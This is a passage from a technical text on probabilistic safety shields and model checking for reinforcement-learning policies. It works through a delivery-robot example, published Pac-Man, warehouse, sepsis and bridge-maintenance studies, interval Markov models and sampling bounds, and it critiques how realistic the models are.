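4. Allow a if δ · r(s, a) ≤ r*(s), and block it otherwise.

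The threshold δ ranges from 0, where the shield blocks nothing, to 1, where it allows only the safest actions. The safest action is always allowed, so the network always has at least one action to choose. The shield stores the risk values in a lookup table, so an engineer can change δ without recomputing them.

With δ = 0.5, an action passes if half its risk is at most the best action's risk. For the robot this gives:

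| State | Risk of fast | Half of it | Risk of slow | Fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | allowed |
| s2 | 0.21 | 0.105 | 0.01 | blocked |
| s3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | blocked |

The risk of "fast" in s2 is 0.21 here, compared with 0.25 under the trained policy, because r is calculated on the assumption that the robot will drive slowly if it reaches s3. The shielded robot drives fast only on dry floor, and its unsafe probability is 0.6 · 0.02 + 0.4 · 0.01 = 0.016.

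The safety bound λ doesn't appear in the rule, so the engineer has to find a suitable δ by trying values and checking the result. At δ = 0.2 the shield starts to allow "fast" in s3, which raises the unsafe probability to 0.032. When δ is below about 0.048, the shield also allows "fast" in s2, and the probability rises to 0.112.

The rule also fails when the lowest risk is zero, because it then blocks every risky action for any δ above 0. On the frozen lake, the shield would allow only "up" in the top row, so the agent would never reach the frisbee. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tested four environments where the lowest risk was zero, and the rule allowed no risky choice in any of them. An additive version avoids this by allowing an action if its risk exceeds the safest action's by at most a fixed amount. For the robot, the excess is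 0.01 in s1, 0.2 in s2 and 0.4 in s3, so a limit of 0.05 gives the same shield as δ = 0.5.

### Pac-Man and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observations in small mazes and wrote it into a PRISM model. The dots affect the score but not the danger, so the model omits them, which cuts the number of states for the classic maze from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². That is still too many for one check, so Storm computed the risks separately for each decision, over only the next 10 steps.

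The results are averages over 300 training episodes of a simple Q-learning agent:

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Win rate without | Win rate with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9×7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 17×6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 17×10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 27×25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The shield raised the score in every maze. But in 16% of games in the smallest maze and practically all games in the largest, a ghost still caught the shielded player before it had collected all the dots. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking 10 steps ahead isn't enough to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. Computing the shield for the largest maze took about five and a half hours on a single processor core.

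In the second test, a forklift collects packages in a warehouse where other forklifts are moving. Here the shield was active only at the crossings closest to the exit, where traffic is heaviest:

| Shielded crossings | Average score | Share of runs won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | −186 | 16% |
| 2 | −27.6 | 31% |
| 4 | 303 | 59% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

Shielding still more crossings had very little further effect. A shield can therefore do most of its work in a few well-chosen states.

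### Placing the shield with a counterexample

In the warehouse, it was easy to guess where the danger was. For a trained policy whose dangerous states are less obvious, a critical subsystem can supply them:

1. Check the policy and find a critical subsystem of its induced chain.
2. Shield the states in the subsystem that offer a choice, and leave the network alone elsewhere.
3. Rebuild the chain with the actions that the shielded system takes, and check it as a new policy.
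4. If the unsafe probability is still above λ, find a critical subsystem of the new chain and shield its states too, or raise δ in those that already have a shield.

For the robot with λ = 0.05, the subsystem consists of s0, s2 and crash, so the shield covers only s2. It blocks "fast" there, and the unsafe probability falls to 0.032. Because the robot has only two actions, blocking one has the same effect as a patch. In the sepsis model, which has 25 treatments, the network could still choose among all the treatments the shield allows.

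An engineer can also start with a lenient shield everywhere and tighten it where necessary. Suppose the bound is 0.03 and δ is 0.1 in every state. The shield then blocks "fast" only in s2, and the crash probability is again 0.032. The two remaining crash paths have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.012. Neither exceeds the bound alone, so the next counterexample must include both, and its subsystem contains s1, s2 and s3. Raising δ to 0.5 in these states also blocks "fast" in s3 and lowers the crash probability to 0.016. If the procedure keeps raising thresholds, it ends at the latest when δ = 1 in every state the policy can reach, which gives the minimum unsafe probability.

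The recheck in step 3 is essential because a partial shield can make a policy less safe. In the earlier variant, s2 has a third action, a detour to a new state where the network's action crashes with probability 0.3 but another action is perfectly safe. The detour has a risk value of 0, so a shield in s2 would block both "fast" and "slow" and force the robot to take it. Without a shield in the new state, the network would take the dangerous action there, and the unsafe probability would rise from 0.112 to 0.6 · 0.02 + 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.132. Adding the new state to the shield prevents this.

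This procedure directly combines published techniques. Jansen and colleagues published the threshold rule and the idea of shielding only critical states, but they chose those states using knowledge of the task. Ji and Filieri use probabilistic counterexamples for training, not to choose which states to shield. The closest published method is in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024), which verifies a trained network and shields it only where it might act unsafely. Its requirement is not probabilistic, so a single possible violation marks a region as unsafe.

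One study trained more than 250 agents on a navigation task and examined the five most successful. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet a verifier found inputs for which each could act unsafely. A shield that checked every decision prevented all collisions but made the agents 31 to 40 times slower. Limiting the shield to the unsafe regions, where the agents made 29% to 45% of their decisions, reduced the slowdown to 13 to 22 times.

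The time saved matters less for a probabilistic shield, which only looks up stored numbers. A more important difference is that Corsi and colleagues' shield covers every region they couldn't prove safe, so the guarantee holds everywhere. A critical subsystem contains just enough of the risk to exceed the bound, so dangerous decisions may remain outside it.

### How small risks add up

Suppose a delivery crosses ten stretches of floor. On each, driving slowly is completely safe and driving fast leads to a crash with probability 0.01. An additive shield with a limit of 0.01 allows "fast" every time, and a robot that always drives fast has an unsafe probability of

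1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096.

This is almost twice the bound of 0.05, which the robot already exceeds on the sixth stretch. Every decision passes the test because r is calculated as if the robot will take no further risks. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can violate the requirement with high probability even if the shield allows each one.

The ratio rule has the same weakness. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent chooses twice between a safe action and one that fails with probability 0.1, then must take a final step that also fails with probability 0.1. The total risk is 0.19 if the agent takes one optional risk and 0.271 if it takes both. With δ = 0.5 the shield allows both, since half of 0.19 is less than 0.1. If the bound is 0.2, the shield should allow the second risk only if the agent avoided the first, but a rule that depends only on the current state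 can't make this distinction.

One remedy is to compute each action's risk assuming the worst later choices instead of the best, and to allow only actions whose risk is at most λ. Jansen and colleagues point out that this can be too restrictive and can leave a state with no allowed action. This happens in s3, where even driving slowly has a risk of 0.1, although the robot reaches s3 so rarely that the whole delivery can easily meet the bound.

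### What a guarantee for the whole run needs

Remembering the risks taken so far isn't enough either, because the unsafe probability also depends on what the policy would do in situations that didn't occur. Heck and colleagues show this with a system that moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a safe action and one that certainly fails, and the probability of failure must not exceed 0.5. A policy that chooses the failing action in only one of the states is therefore safe, but one that chooses it in both is not. In any single run, the shield observes the policy's choice in only one state. If it allows the failing action in both states, it lets the unsafe policy through, and if it blocks the action in either, it interferes with a safe policy that chooses it only there.

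From this, Heck and colleagues prove that for any bound strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems in which no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. A shield that guarantees the bound over a whole run therefore needs a risk limit set in advance for each branch, and will sometimes block a harmless action.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this by adding a risk allowance q to the agent's state. The agent starts with q = λ. With each action, it also chooses an allowance q(s′) for every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

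- Σ Tr(s, a, s′) · q(s′) ≤ q(s), so the average allowance never grows;
- q(s′) ≥ p_min(s′), so no state gets less than the risk that is unavoidable there.

An unsafe state has p_min = 1, so any chance of entering one uses up part of the allowance. For the robot, the first condition at s0 is 0.6 · q(s1) + 0.4 · q(s2) ≤ 0.05. To drive fast on dry floor, the robot sets q(s1) = 0.02, which leaves at most 0.095 for s2. "Fast" in s2 needs at least 0.21, so it is ruled out. "Slow" in s2 followed by "fast" in s3 needs only 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05 and gives a total unsafe probability of 0.032.

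The method also permits random mixtures of actions. If the robot always drives fast in s3, it can drive fast in s2 with probability up to 0.225, the same limit as the stochastic repair in the section on patches.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the bound holds for every memoryless policy in this enlarged model, both during and after training, if the safety-relevant transition probabilities are known and the values used for p_min are never too low. Ordinary value iteration, the standard way to compute p_min, approaches it from below, so they use newer algorithms that provide an upper bound. The guarantee applies to each run separately, so with λ = 0.05, training for 10,000 runs could still cause about 500 crashes.

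Heck and colleagues build a shield from recorded behaviour instead. At first, the shield allows only the safest actions. The method then goes through a log of situations, each with its full history and the agent's choice. It allows a logged choice if even the worst policy that the shield would then permit stays within the bound. An online version collects the log while the agent runs but updates the shield only between runs, because updating it during a run would invalidate the guarantee.

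The table shows results for agents that maximise reward and ignore safety. The last two columns give the share of the agent's choices that each shield allows:

| Environment | Bound | Unsafe probability: no shield | Additive shield | Log-based shield | Allowed: safest actions only | Allowed: log-based shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slippery corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.100 | 2.0% | 20.2% |
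| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.050 | 77.1% | 84.8% |
| Drone, small map | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.200 | 20.7% | 65.6% |
| Drone, large map | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0.139 | 0.200 | 16.0% | 74.3% |

In two of these four cases, the additive shield blocked nothing, leaving the unsafe probability far above the bound in one and somewhat above it in the other. Across all 36 combinations of environment, agent and bound, the unsafe probability exceeded the bound in 12 with the additive shield and in none with the log-based shield. The additive shield can still be the better choice where it happens to work. On the large drone map, it kept the unsafe probability within the bound and allowed 91.5% of the agent's choices.

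The online shield was only slightly stricter than the one built from a log, and it handled at least 700 decisions per second, including the simulation. The largest model had about 87,000 states. The main drawback is the amount of data required, since most of the shields needed around 40,000 construction steps to approach their final share of allowed choices.

Shields that depend on history also make the recheck harder, because the shielded policy has a memory. To use COOL-MC, an engineer has to include that memory in the state, for example as the remaining allowance. Heck and colleagues tested a memoryless version that keeps the guarantee. It did about as well in power management, but in the corridor with a bound of 0.1 it allowed only the safest actions.

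Two recent methods work without a complete environment model but give weaker guarantees. *ProSh* (2025) also adds a risk allowance to the state, but estimates the risk with a critic network, so its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. Its theoretical results focus on deterministic environments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) builds on shields that usually look only one or a few steps ahead. Its critic estimates the probability that an entire option, a sequence of actions such as driving to the next junction, will finish safely. The paper reports considerably safer training in a simulated city, with task performance equal to that of the step-by-step shield. Other shields use a learned MDP, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so errors in the MDP carry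 over to the shield.

### Shielding during training

A shield that is active from the first episode prevents many accidents during exploration. It can also speed up learning, because the agent spends less time on runs that end early in failure. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shielded agents learned to cross grids with lava and slippery ground. With a risk threshold of either 0.01 or 0.001, they earned high rewards early and had few accidents. An agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it slipped into the lava throughout training.

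The disadvantage of blocking actions with a shield is that the network may never learn to avoid them. How much it learns depends on what the training algorithm does when the shield replaces an action. *Shield Synthesis for AI* (Könighofer, 2019) describes two options besides updating the value of the action the agent took. The algorithm can punish the blocked action or give it the same reward as its replacement.

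Suppose the robot's Q-values in s2 are again 0.7 for "fast" and 0.6 for "slow", and the shield replaces "fast" with "slow". If the algorithm updates only "slow", the value of "fast" stays at 0.7 and the network keeps selecting it. If the algorithm also gives "fast" the reward for "slow", the two values converge, and the network no longer favors either action. If the algorithm penalizes "fast", a single penalty can lower its value below that of "slow", as in the earlier retraining example, and the network starts to select "slow" without the shield's correction. In a neural network, the penalty may also lower the value of "fast" in s1, where driving fast is allowed.

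Checking the trained network with and without its shield shows how much its safety depends on the shield. If the network still proposes "fast" everywhere, the unsafe probability is 0.016 with the shield and 0.112 without it, so losing the shield through a failure or because someone switches it off adds 0.096 to that probability. If the network has learned to drive slowly on wet floor, the unsafe probability is 0.016 with or without the shield.

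### Adding a shield to a finished policy

Adding a shield to a trained policy is quicker than retraining it and leaves the weights unchanged. But the network was trained without the shield, so replacing an action may lead to states where the network acts badly. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reduces this problem with a fallback controller, a simple program that provably keeps the system inside a safe region. The shield predicts the next state and keeps the network's action if that state lies in the region; otherwise, the fallback controller chooses the action. This method also uses a requirement without probabilities.

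A finished policy can also get stuck if its only route to the goal requires a blocked action. It may then wait or drive in circles indefinitely, staying safe but never reaching the goal. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ when the agent stops making progress and restoring it afterwards. The recheck then has to include the periods with the lower δ, because the additional actions could push the probability of an unsafe outcome above the bound.

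An engineer can also combine the two approaches by adding the shield to the finished policy, then training it further with the shield active and a penalty for blocked actions. The network can then be trained on the states that the shield leads it into. The shield can also stay in place after training, so that if the network loses a safe decision it had learned, this doesn't immediately cause an accident.

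## When the environment model is only approximate

Every patch, retrained policy and shield in the previous sections depends on numbers in the environment model, such as the delivery robot's 0.1 chance of sliding from s2 to s3. Engineers estimate these numbers from measurements or choose them by judgement, but the model checker treats them as exact. A wrong number can produce a false counterexample, leading the engineer to repair a decision that was already safe enough. It can also cause the model checker to miss a real counterexample, or make an inadequate repair look sufficient.

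### Where the errors come from

The simplest error is a badly estimated probability. Let x be the chance that the robot slides from s2 to s3 when it drives slowly. With the patch "slow in s2", the unsafe probability is

0.6 · 0.02 + 0.4 · x · 0.5 = 0.012 + 0.2x.

The model assumes x = 0.1, which gives 0.032, within the bound of 0.05. If the true x is above 0.19, the robot exceeds the bound and the repair fails.

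The counterexample behind the patch also has a margin. The probability of its path (s0, s2, crash) is 0.4 times the chance of a crash when driving fast in s2. This chance is 0.2 in the model, and the path exceeds the bound only if it is above 0.125. If the true value were 0.1, the path would have probability 0.04 and the counterexample would be spurious, meaning that it exists only in the model. The trained policy would still be unsafe, because its three crash paths together would have probability 0.072. A spurious counterexample therefore doesn't show that a policy is safe. If the model's estimate were 0.04, the check would return 0.048 and miss the violation.

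Merging states can make the check report false violations or miss real ones, even if every probability is a correct average. Suppose the model merges s1 and s2 into one "floor" state that is 60% dry and 40% wet, and the builder queries the network there with the dry-floor input. The policy that drives slowly only on wet floor has an unsafe probability of 0.016, but in the merged model it appears to drive fast everywhere except in s3, so the check returns 0.096 and reports a violation that doesn't exist. The policy that drives fast only on wet floor has an unsafe probability of 0.106, but it appears to drive slowly until it reaches s3, so the check returns 0.026 and misses the violation. A repair chosen in the merged model can fail for the same reason. Splitting the state again, as Ji and Filieri do with their boxes, removes the error.

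A variable missing from the model can hide a group of cases that violate the bound. Suppose x = 0.1 is the average for a fleet in which nine out of ten robots have good tyres and slide with probability 0.05, while the tenth has worn tyres and slides with probability 0.55. The patched fleet still has an average unsafe probability of 0.032, but the probability for a robot with worn tyres is 0.122. If the bound has to hold for each robot, the state must include tyre wear.

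A missing variable can also bias the data. If human operators slowed down only where they saw oil, and the records don't mention oil, driving slowly will look more dangerous than it is. The engineer may then see a counterexample for a slow policy that is safe, or reject a repair that would work.

A model can be accurate when the engineer checks the policy and wrong a year later. If the tyres wear until x passes 0.19, the repair stops working even though the policy hasn't changed. A counterexample can also become outdated, for example if the building gets a less slippery floor. More measurements from the old conditions don't help in either case, so someone has to keep counting slides after deployment.

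A repair with a larger margin also helps. If the patch makes the robot drive slowly in s3 as well as s2, the unsafe probability is 0.012 + 0.04x, which stays within the bound up to x = 0.95. The main benefit of adding s3 is that the repair then hardly depends on x.

### Intervals instead of single numbers

An interval Markov chain gives each transition a lower and an upper limit instead of one probability. An interval MDP does the same for a model in which the actions have yet to be chosen. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains that, for each state and action, the lower limits must sum to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1. Otherwise no probability distribution fits the intervals.

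The check then computes the highest and lowest unsafe probabilities that the intervals allow. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) uses robust value iteration for this kind of calculation, which both PRISM and Storm implement. For the highest unsafe probability, it repeats two steps in every state until the danger values settle:

1. Give each next state its lower limit.
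2. Hand out the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous next state and filling each one up to its upper limit.

For the lowest unsafe probability, step 2 starts with the least dangerous state.

Suppose the measurements for "fast in s2" give intervals of 0.1 to 0.3 for a crash, 0.05 to 0.15 for s3 and 0.6 to 0.8 for the goal. The lower limits sum to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to distribute. In the worst case, 0.2 of this goes to the crash and 0.05 to s3, so the danger in s2 is 0.3 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.35. In the best case, 0.2 goes to the goal and 0.05 to s3, so the danger is 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.15. If all other probabilities are exact, the trained policy's unsafe probability lies between 0.072 and 0.152, so the policy violates the bound of 0.05 in every model that fits the intervals.

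If the worst case is within the bound, the policy is safe for all values in the intervals. If even the best case exceeds it, the policy is unsafe for all of them. If the bound lies between the two, the data don't show whether the policy is safe.

An engineer can test a critical subsystem in a similar way, by setting each transition probability to the lower limit of its interval. If the unsafe probability still exceeds the bound, the counterexample is valid for all probabilities in the intervals. The path s0, s2, crash fails this test because its probability is only 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.04. All three crash paths together pass, with a probability of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.012 = 0.062. Uncertainty about the model can therefore require a larger counterexample.

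### How many trials the repair needs

Suppose the engineer has measured x by driving the robot slowly over wet floor 100 times, and it slid 10 times. A 95% interval from Hoeffding's inequality extends

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 100)) = 0.136

on either side of the observed frequency, so x could be as high as 0.236. The patched robot's worst-case unsafe probability is then 0.059, and the data don't establish that the repair works. At the same frequency, 228 trials are enough to bring the upper limit below 0.19.

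The engineer can avoid the extra trials by patching s3 too, which lowers the worst case to 0.021 with the existing data. Another option is to use a tighter interval. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) suggests the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution. For 10 slides in 100 trials, its upper limit is 0.176, and the worst case is 0.047, just within the bound. The engineer should choose the type of interval before seeing the data, because picking whichever gives the better result weakens the stated confidence.

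So far, x has been the only uncertain number. If an engineer estimates many transitions with 95% confidence each, some of the intervals will probably miss the true value. To get an overall confidence of 1 − δ, *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* divides the permitted error equally among all combinations of state, action and next state:

γ = δ / |S × A × S|,

where γ is the permitted error for each interval. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true MDP then lies within all the intervals, and the worst case for a policy is a valid bound on its real performance.

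This guarantee takes many more measurements. The patched robot's chain depends on four numbers: the chance of wet floor, the chance of a crash on dry floor, the chance of a slide and the chance of a crash in s3. If the engineer measures each one 100 times, observes frequencies that match the model, and divides an error probability of 0.05 among them, the worst-case unsafe probability is about 0.18. Reducing it to 0.05 takes around 6,000 trials for each number. Most of the increase comes from having to measure very precisely small probabilities such as the 0.02 chance of a crash on dry floor. Dividing the error probability contributes less, because the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of 1/γ.

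### Choosing what to measure next

Equal numbers of trials are wasteful because some transitions affect the unsafe probability much more than others. Sensitivity analysis measures this effect. If a small amount of probability in state s moves from next state s′ to s″, the unsafe probability changes by that amount times

e(s) · [p(s″) − p(s′)],

the expected visits to s multiplied by the difference in danger. For the patched robot, the sensitivity is 0.6 for a crash on dry floor, 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.2 for a slide in s2, 0.04 for a crash in s3, and 0.03 for the chance of wet floor.

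The most sensitive transition isn't always the best one to measure, because the engineer may already know it well. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, therefore compute how much one more sample should narrow the final result. In their example, a vehicle crosses several types of terrain to deliver a package and may slip on each of them. The estimated slipping probabilities give an expected journey of 25.51 steps, compared with 21.62 for the true values:

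| Terrain | True chance of slipping | Estimate | Samples | Sensitivity of journey length | Expected change in upper bound from one more sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 12 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 36 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 60 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 22 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

The journey length is most sensitive to terrain 4, but the next sample should come from terrain 1, which has only 12 samples and happens to have the worst estimate. The estimate for terrain 3 also has a large error, but this doesn't affect the journey length because the vehicle never crosses that terrain. A repair could change the route so that it does, so an engineer should repeat the analysis after every repair.

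Suppose the robot has made 10,000 recorded fast runs on dry floor but only 100 slow runs on wet floor. The unsafe probability is three times as sensitive to the crash probability on dry floor as to the one on wet floor. But with Hoeffding intervals, one more slow run on wet floor lowers the worst-case unsafe probability about 330 times as much as one more fast run on dry floor.

Badings and colleagues compute these derivatives for models with more than a million states and thousands of parameters. When there are too many parameters to examine one by one, they use a linear program to find the few with the largest effect, which is orders of magnitude faster in practice. They also use the derivatives to guide sampling while learning an unknown Markov chain with hundreds of parameters. Several states can share one parameter, such as the chance of slipping on a type of terrain. If a robot has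 500 wet positions that share this parameter, a trial at one position improves the estimate for all of them.

### Failures that never appear in the data

Badings and colleagues assume that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, but recorded data may not show them all. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) notes that if a transition has probability at least p, the chance that it never appears in y trials is at most (1 − p)ʸ.

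In the robot's model, driving slowly in s2 never leads directly to a crash. If the true chance were 0.01, there would be a 0.37 probability of seeing no such crash in 100 trials. The patched robot's unsafe probability would then be 0.036 instead of 0.032, so the omission would do little harm. The unsafe probability would exceed the bound only if the chance of a crash were above 0.045, and 100 trials would then contain no such crash only about 1% of the time.

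Loops make missing transitions much more serious. Suppose a machine repeats the same cycle indefinitely and fails with probability 0.0001 per cycle. Records of 1,000 cycles would show no failure about 90% of the time. A model built from such failure-free records has no path to failure, so it gives an unsafe probability of 0, although the true probability of eventually failing is 1.

An interval from 0 to some small upper limit allows for a transition that nobody has observed. For the machine, this gives a best case of 0 and a worst case of 1, which correctly reflects how little the data show about an unlimited run. A requirement with a time limit would give a more informative answer.

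Robust value iteration can compute the unsafe probability directly even when intervals include zero, according to *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*. Such intervals make more complex requirements harder to check, such as "the robot returns to its charging station again and again". *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that checking these requirements becomes similar to solving a game, because the worst case can remove a transition altogether. The paper provides algorithms for this case, with probabilistic guarantees for models learned from samples. An engineer who knows that a transition exists can avoid the problem by replacing its lower limit of zero with a tiny positive number.

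### Building a model from recorded runs

Some systems have no written environment model, only recorded runs. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, turn such runs into a small model, check it with Storm, and then search for failures that the model misses. Their method has four steps:

1. Group similar recorded states under readable descriptions, such as "near the start", and estimate the probabilities of moving between groups. The result is an abstract graph of the policy's behaviour.
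2. Train a risk critic, which predicts the future safety cost of an action in a state, and label groups with a high predicted cost "unsafe".
3. Use Storm to check the probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe group.
4. If Storm finds no violation, run the policy from the recorded states with the highest risk. Where a state is too similar to the recorded data, alter it towards less familiar ones. Count a violation when the critic's estimate exceeds a threshold.

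Le and colleagues train five networks on the recorded data and judge how familiar a state is by how much the networks disagree. Strong disagreement suggests that the data contain few similar cases.

They tested the method on two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and on an insulin-dosing simulation. They ran the search even where Storm had already found a violation. Storm found 5 to 11 violations per environment, while a search of 100 episodes found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2. For insulin dosing, a competing method that searches only for high risk found the most violations, 100, but they were much closer to the recorded data than those from the new method.

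Storm's low numbers are partly due to the graph, which kept the policy's own action in 83% of the groups in Navigation2, 51% in Maze and only 37% in insulin dosing. For insulin dosing, Storm was mostly checking actions that the policy doesn't take. Graphs built with K-means, a standard clustering method, kept the policy's action even less often (60%, 36% and 25%), and Storm found only two violations in them, both in Navigation2.

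A poor graph can also produce false violations. The path to a violation could combine states that the grouping merged by mistake, or end in a group that the critic wrongly labelled "unsafe". Le and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that a violation found by Storm proves with certainty that the policy is unsafe. To confirm a violation, an engineer has to reproduce the failure in the original environment and, for a probability bound, estimate how often it occurs.

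The search results also need confirmation, because an altered state may be unreachable and a high estimate from the critic doesn't mean a collision occurred. Since the search deliberately starts in dangerous states, its count doesn't measure the failure rate.

Le and colleagues also added a shield that switches to a safer policy when the critic predicts high risk. Storm then found no violations on the abstract graph, but the search still found 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2. This is good evidence that finding no violations on an abstract graph can be misleading. It is weaker evidence for how well the shield works, because the same critic triggers the shield and counts the violations. The shield and the count would both miss a danger that the critic underestimates.

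The method comes with a theorem that the probability of missing any violation is at most δ. It rests on three assumptions:

- Every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a group marked as high-risk.
- The critic's error is below a fixed limit for every state and action.
- The five networks recognise unfamiliar cases, with a failure probability of at most δ.

The first assumption rules out most of the hidden failures that the search is supposed to find. The theorem's bound also doesn't depend on how many episodes the search runs, although 100 episodes can't explore every unfamiliar region of a large environment. The theorem is about finding unsafe runs, not how probable they are, so it can't show that the delivery robot, which can crash under any policy, meets its probability bound of 0.05.

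### How realistic is the sepsis model?

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built ICU-Sepsis, the MDP that Gross checked with COOL-MC. They divided the hospital records into four-hour steps, grouped the patients' conditions into states with K-means, and estimated the transition probabilities by counting. If doctors had used a treatment 20 times or fewer in a state, the model gives it the average effect there of the treatments used more than 20 times.

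This rule hides some counterexamples by design. If a policy chose a dangerous treatment that doctors rarely used, the model would assign that treatment the results of an average reasonable one. In a state with only one allowed treatment, all 25 choices have the same effect, so even an absurd dose counts as optimal. Gross's lowest possible survival probability, 0.633, therefore covers only treatments that doctors used fairly often. Choosing treatments at random gives a survival probability of 0.78, the same as the doctors' estimated policy.

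Lowering the limit from 20 to 5, the value used in earlier work, raises the best possible survival probability from 0.88 to 0.96, although only 77% of the patients in the records survived. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that the optimal policy exploits rare treatments that turned out well by chance. A search for the best policy favours such lucky estimates, and they are more likely when the limit is low. As a simplified example, if a treatment's true survival rate is 77%, six patients in a row survive with probability 0.21, and 21 in a row with probability 0.004.

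As a further test, Choudhary and colleagues removed allowed treatments at random, 32 times for each setting. Survival varied more in the model with the limit of 5, which supports their explanation. They also repeated the grouping with 30 random seeds and found no significant differences between the resulting models. So the model is fairly stable under random variation in the grouping, though all 30 versions use the same patient measurements.

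Even 21 observations leave a lot of uncertainty. A 95% Hoeffding interval for a single transition extends 0.30 on either side of the estimate. If the engineer divides the 5% error probability over all 12.9 million combinations of state, action and next state, the interval extends 0.69 on either side. Many treatments have more data, and a tighter type of interval would give narrower bounds. Still, the survival probability of 0.8751 is calculated to four decimal places, which is more precision than the patient data support.

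A useful test of any model is to run in it the policy that produced the data and compare the results with the records. Here the doctors' estimated policy gives a survival probability of 0.78, against 0.77 in the records, and an average treatment length of 9.22 steps, against 13.27. The match in survival is reassuring, but the 31% difference in length suggests that the patient groups leave out something that affects how long treatment lasts.

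The model also leaves out the danger of abruptly changing the dose of blood-pressure drugs, so a policy that makes large dose changes could look safe. Gross adds that the data come from 2001 to 2012 and that treatment has changed since. Choudhary and colleagues intended the model as a benchmark for learning algorithms and warn against using it for medical decisions. It works well as a benchmark and as a test case for a model checker, but a counterexample found in it is at most a reason to ask a doctor about the policy.

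### The bridge model and what it leaves out

The bridge model is less realistic. Only the deterioration rates for ratings 4 to 7 come from earlier research, where they applied to the cables of a single bridge. Gross chose the other rates himself. Without maintenance, a bridge loses at most one rating level a year, so it can't collapse suddenly from good condition. Yet the study's introduction cites the 2024 collapse of the Carola Bridge in Dresden as a reminder that failure can come without warning. The minimum failure probability of 0 depends on leaving out sudden collapses. The three bridges also deteriorate independently, so a flood can't damage all of them at once, even though they cross the same river.

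The policy receives the exact condition of every bridge, whereas real inspectors can differ by several points on the scale and often miss damage below the surface. A partially observable MDP could represent this uncertainty, but it would need data on inspection accuracy, and Gross points out that such data rarely exist. A simpler option would be to let the network act on any rating within one or two points of the true one, and have Storm compute the highest failure probability. COOL-MC already does something similar for the taxi's imprecise fuel gauge.

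Gross tested the policy in slightly different environments by changing the budget without retraining. The probability of using up the money rose from 1.17 · 10⁻⁶ with a budget of 10 to 2.02 · 10⁻⁶ with 9, and fell to 4.69 · 10⁻⁷ with 11. Varying the deterioration rates in the same way and recomputing the failure probability would be more informative, because those rates are artificial and directly affect safety.

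Gross's platelet model follows a published ordering problem for a regional blood bank in the Netherlands, so its structure has a firmer basis. But the best policy's stockout probability of 3 in 10 billion depends on the probability of extremely rare surges in demand, which no realistic amount of data could confirm.

### Is a small model enough for debugging?

In the bridge study, Gross claims that a smaller model is enough for debugging if it captures the essential structure of the training environment, because faults such as a bias towards one bridge are in the policy.

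The study doesn't test this claim, because the policy was trained and checked in the same MDP. The closest evidence in this line of work is the frozen lake example, where the policy was trained in a separate simulator, but the PRISM model was no smaller than the original environment. For large problems, the sepsis study recommends the opposite order, training in a smaller MDP and checking the policy in the original one. This is safer because the result then holds for the larger model.

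Part of the claim is plausible, because a network gives the same action for the same input wherever that input comes from. If the bridge policy neglects maintenance whenever the input year is near the end of the plan, it will do so in any environment that supplies the same inputs.

But a small model can miss the inputs that matter. Suppose the robot's real environment has 500 wet positions, which it visits equally often, and the network drives fast at half of them. It always drives fast on dry floor and slowly in s3. The true unsafe probability is

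0.012 + 0.4 · (0.5 · 0.21 + 0.5 · 0.01) = 0.056,

which violates the bound. A small model with one wet position gives either 0.016 or 0.096, depending on which position the engineer chose to represent the others. With the lower result, the engineer would find nothing to repair.

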